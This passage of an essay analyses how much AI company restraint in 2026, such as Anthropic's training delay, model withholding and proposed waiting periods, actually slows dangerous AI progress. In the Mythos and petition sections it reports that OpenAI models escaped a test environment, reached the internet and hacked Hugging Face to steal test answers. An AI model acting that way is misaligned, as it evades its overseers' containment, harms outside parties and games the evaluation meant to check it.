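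OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military's classified networks that same night. Altman said it contained the same two limits. Critics said its wording relied too much on existing law, and within days OpenAI added clearer language about surveillance.

Amodei's refusal does well on the replacement test, because Altman accepted terms that Amodei would not. It fails the action test if the outcome is whether the American military got advanced AI, since another supplier was ready within hours. Its effect on the contract terms is harder to judge. Lee (2026) reported on 26 February that employees of OpenAI and Google were signing a petition against the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. The petition and the news coverage of Anthropic's refusal would have made it awkward for Altman to sign a contract with no limits, so the dispute may have made OpenAI's promises somewhat stronger.

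### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software first.

Rivals caught up within months. Nolan reports that American officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. On 21 July, 15 weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. The models had found a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. By then Anthropic had launched a model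 of the same class as Mythos for general use, with safeguards, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement.

By the usual measure, the restriction barely passes the persistence test. But any flaws the chosen organisations fixed during those nine weeks stayed fixed after a competitor caught up, so the restriction may have had some lasting value, depending on how many they fixed. Another executive might have done the same. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, although Amodei was one of its research leaders at the time.

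The announcement also pushed the Trump administration into deciding which models companies could release, according to Axios. This may turn out to be its largest effect. It probably depended more on what the model could do than on who ran the company, because the same report from any lab would have alarmed officials.

The executives have differed more over whether people should be able to download their models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes this as a disagreement over whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it. From 2023 Zuckerberg let outsiders download Meta's Llama models, while Amodei would have been very unlikely to do the same with Claude. Meta cannot recall the copies, just as CERN could not take back the web. But Chinese companies now offer better downloadable models, so developers who want one would probably have it by now even if Zuckerberg had not released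 Llama.

### The employees' petition

The Hugging Face break-in alarmed people inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and institutions that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

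The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when 867 people had given their names and 267 had signed anonymously. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate of how many of each company's staff had signed:

| Company | Signatories | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
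| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

More than 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter to bring Altman back. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the petition was only a day old and its signatories didn't threaten to leave, though they include some of the most senior people in the field, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Even so, a company can carry on after losing 3% of its staff, but not after losing 90%.

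The petition was also not much of a revolt, because Amodei signed it, both companies endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it understated the danger. Thezvi agreed that it was vague, but thought it had to be to get so many signatures.

The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they slowed together. If Axios is right, a chief executive's promise to slow down means little.

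An executive who really fears losing control of AI may see it differently. Suppose that she gives the possible outcomes these values:

- she and all her rivals slow down: 3
- she races and all her rivals slow down: 2
- she races and so does at least one rival: 1
- she slows down and at least one rival races: 0

If *p* is the chance that all her rivals slow down, then slowing is worth 3*p* to her and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so she should slow down if *p* is more than a half. With three rivals who would each slow down with an independent probability of 0.8, *p* is 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is just high enough for her to slow down. With a fourth such rival, *p* falls to about 0.41, and she races. (In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 3, and she would race whatever *p* was.) The values are invented, but they show how executives who all sincerely want to slow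 down could keep racing because they don't trust each other enough.

### Nine hours in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps to address this problem. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and said the others required cooperation.

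Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times, in US Eastern time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes his essay |
| About 11 a.m. | Musk, whose company SpaceX includes a frontier lab, writes that "Dario is right" |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman agrees that the labs need to pace the frontier |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis writes that the essay points in the right direction |

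Altman had already told reporters in July that the labs needed to pace development, before Amodei's essay appeared to persuade three rivals in nine hours. He also argued for pacing in an interview with Fortune the day before the essay came out, according to Berkowitz and to Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026). The two men were reacting to the same events. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned that week with a public warning. Members of Congress were also demanding action before the November elections. The call for a slowdown was close to a simultaneous discovery, and somebody else would probably have made it that month if Amodei had not.

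Musk's agreement is better evidence of influence, because he had stayed out of the earlier calls. But agreeing with an essay is easy, and he made no specific commitment that day.

Amodei had more effect on what the companies promised. Altman called the proposal for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic started working with such evaluators in the autumn, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). This is the best example so far of the race to the top, because a rival adopted a practice soon after Anthropic committed to it and then carried it out. It is too early to know whether the arrangement will survive a report that seriously embarrasses one of the companies.

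### The critics

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks the large labs want rules because only they can afford to comply, a strategy usually called regulatory capture. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. On the night Amodei's essay came out, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, people would know their motives.

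Sacks is right that the proposals could help the large labs, but that doesn't show that their leaders are insincere. Rules can favour a company without anyone planning it, as the rules on recombinant DNA may have favoured Genentech. His dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, and the companies have partly met it with modest steps. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Legislators could address much of his objection about costs by applying the rules only to the most expensive models, although small models can be dangerous too.

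Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has argued that faster progress makes AI safer, because developers use much of the extra computing power to make models check their own answers. This has been true of many ordinary mistakes. His argument is weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, where more capable models did more damage than weaker ones could have. Huang also has a financial interest in faster progress, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Amodei has the opposite interest, since a common limit on the pace of AI development would protect his company's lead.

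Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the proposed measures would deal with the risk Amodei described. He also repeated Anthropic's statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion the company wanted. Amodei accepts a similar limit for countries. He says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

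American competition law is a further obstacle, because rivals who agree to produce less may be breaking it. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against making specific promises to rivals.

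### An accord without a law

On 29 September executives including Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman met Trump at the White House (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026). Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

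Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So in 17 days his proposal, or something like it, went from one company's promise to a statement by most of the industry. The part that would have slowed anyone down was not in that statement. Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and no executive could change his mind about that in two weeks.

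By early December there was still no new federal law and no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen. On 30 November the executives appealed again. Amodei published an outline for legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact. Some states had already acted without the executives. In September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

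Technology leaders had found it easier to stop a federal rule than to obtain one. In May, Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI, and many people in Washington were sure he would, but technology billionaires persuaded him not to (Fortune, 2026). They succeeded even though polls showed that most Americans, including most Republicans, were worried about AI, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters had just urged him to have the government test powerful models before release. They only had to convince Trump to stop the order, whereas a federal law would need majorities in both houses of Congress and his signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

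## How much time one AI company's restraint buys

A company that stops work on its own cannot make its rivals stop. Suppose the leading lab would build a model with some dangerous ability in June, and its closest rival would do so in September. If the leader takes six weeks off, the ability arrives in the middle of July. If it takes a year off, or closes down, the ability arrives in September anyway. In general:

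*delay to the world = length of the pause or lead over the next rival, whichever is shorter*

A company that isn't in the lead delays nothing by pausing, and the same goes for either of two companies that are level.

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If "a few months" means three, one American company can delay a given ability by three months at most, however long it stops. If all the American companies stopped together, the limit would be 6 to 12 months.

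### How a lead can grow or shrink

The formula assumes that a rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, which is only roughly true. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, training their own models on the output of better ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A joint American slowdown could therefore buy more time than today's gap suggests.

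The gap may also widen by itself. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If China needs nine months to match today's best American model, and American labs need another 12 months to reach some dangerous ability, China would take 9 + 12 × 1.9 months to reach it, or about 32. The Americans could then lose nearly 20 months and still get there first.

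That is a best case, because Chinese companies have so far stayed close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes Chinese labs as not far behind in model intelligence. Copying probably explains part of this, so the 20 months would depend on preventing it.

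### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic was already working with outside evaluators. Amodei's essay also described these voluntary measures:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models.
- It moved researchers from capabilities research, which makes models more able, to work on safety.
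- As an experiment, it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it.

Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

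Anthropic may not have lost much ground. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

The pause on releases keeps new models from customers but not from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) makes a similar criticism of rules that only block dangerous releases. A company can continue its research under such rules, and somebody may steal the results if its security is poor.

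### Days, weeks and months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures with a model in which better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better ones. The day after Amodei's essay, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

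The waiting periods have a larger effect. Amodei proposed a law that would initially require waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, and Lifland estimated the effects of both this legal requirement and Anthropic's own version.

| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
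| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of wide distributions. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait applies the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed a start in January 2027 and a rule that covers every small improvement to a model. He calls this generous, and a company would have an incentive to argue that its latest update was too minor to count.

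*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same group's model to a later milestone, superintelligence. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two sets of results are consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because any mistake in the model would affect both.

In each case the final delay is longer than one wait but much shorter than the waits for every new model added together. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would pass before AI reached a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found. Their figure is lower because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only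 slightly worse.

The delay builds up over time. Suppose research speed is proportional to the ability of the model helping with it, and that this ability would double every 90 days without any wait. If researchers always have to use the model from 14 days earlier, each doubling takes about 99 days, so after three doublings they are four weeks late. This is why the table shows longer delays for the later milestone.

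### Why six weeks shrink to three days

Delaying a training run has little effect on the research behind it. During the six-week delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their algorithms and data with the models they already have, and they can use the computing power reserved for the run for experiments. When the run starts in January instead of November, it will use better methods and should produce a better model. The main loss is that researchers must wait longer to use that model in their next round of research.

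annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang", and for this reason prefers restricting how companies use a new model to restricting when they train the next one. Catching up isn't automatic, though. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction leads to a later burst of progress only if it ends suddenly and developers can largely get back to where they would have been. A delay of six weeks probably meets both conditions, but a delay of several years might not, since researchers can only do so much without training large models.

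Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. It would be too low if, for example, a newly pretrained model made some research possible for the first time, because six weeks without it would then slow progress more than a smooth curve implies. The estimate could also be too high. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using such a public promise as cover would be so outrageous that an employee would probably expose it.

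Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is compatible with Lifland's figure, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic loses by delaying. A company can lose six weeks of sales of its best product while having little effect on when anyone builds a dangerous one.

The lead-time limit applies to the waiting periods too. If Anthropic alone waits 14 days and has a three-month lead, the world could get the full delay shown in the table, but it gets none of that delay if OpenAI is level with Anthropic.

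Cutting the computing power used for research has a much larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capabilities research. In their example of a lab today, the share is 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid self-improvement by a year. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, so elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine them. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates even the waiting period he wants in law would provide only a few months.

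### Effects outside the model

Forecasts of this kind hold other people's behaviour fixed, but Amodei's main purpose was to change it. He presented the measures as a demonstration of principles that he wants Congress to enact. A law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If the measures raise the chance of such a law by five percentage points, they add an expected delay of three days (5% of 60), the same as the direct effect of the training delay. An increase of 20 points would add 12 days.

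There is little evidence on the size of this effect. The September endorsements led only to a voluntary accord. Amodei notes that the accord called for steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators, but evaluators cost a company much less than idle computers do. Rivals are also unlikely to copy a costly measure unless they believe it is really being carried out. Larsen and Dean therefore want independent auditors to verify how each company uses its computing power. Such audits would also make a later law quicker to write.

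The models of delay also leave out what people do with the time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it also lengthens the period in which people live with AI models that are already dangerous. When the lab instead took computing power from its customers early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a case with lower initial risk. Of the rules tested that also slowed capabilities research, the best lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

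In Gan's model, moving resources into safety matters far more than the delay does, so Anthropic's transfer of researchers should help more than its late training run. The result depends on how much a given amount of research improves safety, and Lifland is pessimistic about that. He thinks making superintelligent AI reliably safe will take many years of slower progress, so a few busy months would not be nearly enough.

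Better security has a more predictable benefit. If a rival steals the weights of the leading model, the company that built it immediately loses its lead and any time it could have gained by pausing later. Six weeks spent protecting the weights might therefore preserve a lead of months.

### The case for and against stopping alone

Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a careful company can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

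How much time one AI company gains by holding back depends on how likely the others are to follow. Suppose the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if everyone stops. Anthropic should then stop if the chance that its rivals will join it is more than 57%, but a chance that high seems far too optimistic at present.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, thinks this kind of reasoning attacks the wrong proposal. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a pause that ends if nobody else joins. The company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals.

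This changes the calculation a great deal, because a company that resumes after a short pause has lost some ground but is still in the race. Its chance of a good outcome might fall from 80% to 77% rather than to 60%, so only a 17% chance that the others will follow is needed to justify the pause. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

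Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is warier and thinks it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position. He prefers adjusting the speed as the risks change. A short pause may weaken a company's position only slightly. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed at least one frontier lab by weeks to months, so a steadier company might be no slower overall.

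Other critics think Anthropic is giving up far too little. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei has offered to slow down to 85. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Because his proposal is for a government, it isn't subject to the limit of a few months that applies to any one company.

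Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether Anthropic needs its lead. By racing, Anthropic encourages other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race, and Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can set an example from behind, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by falling out of first place than its defenders fear. But a less careful company in first place could do harm that Anthropic's example from second place would not prevent.

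Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has tried Irving's version. OpenAI delayed in September because of a security failure, and Anthropic's delay depends on whether its own safety work is ready, so neither gave a rival a reason to slow down in return.
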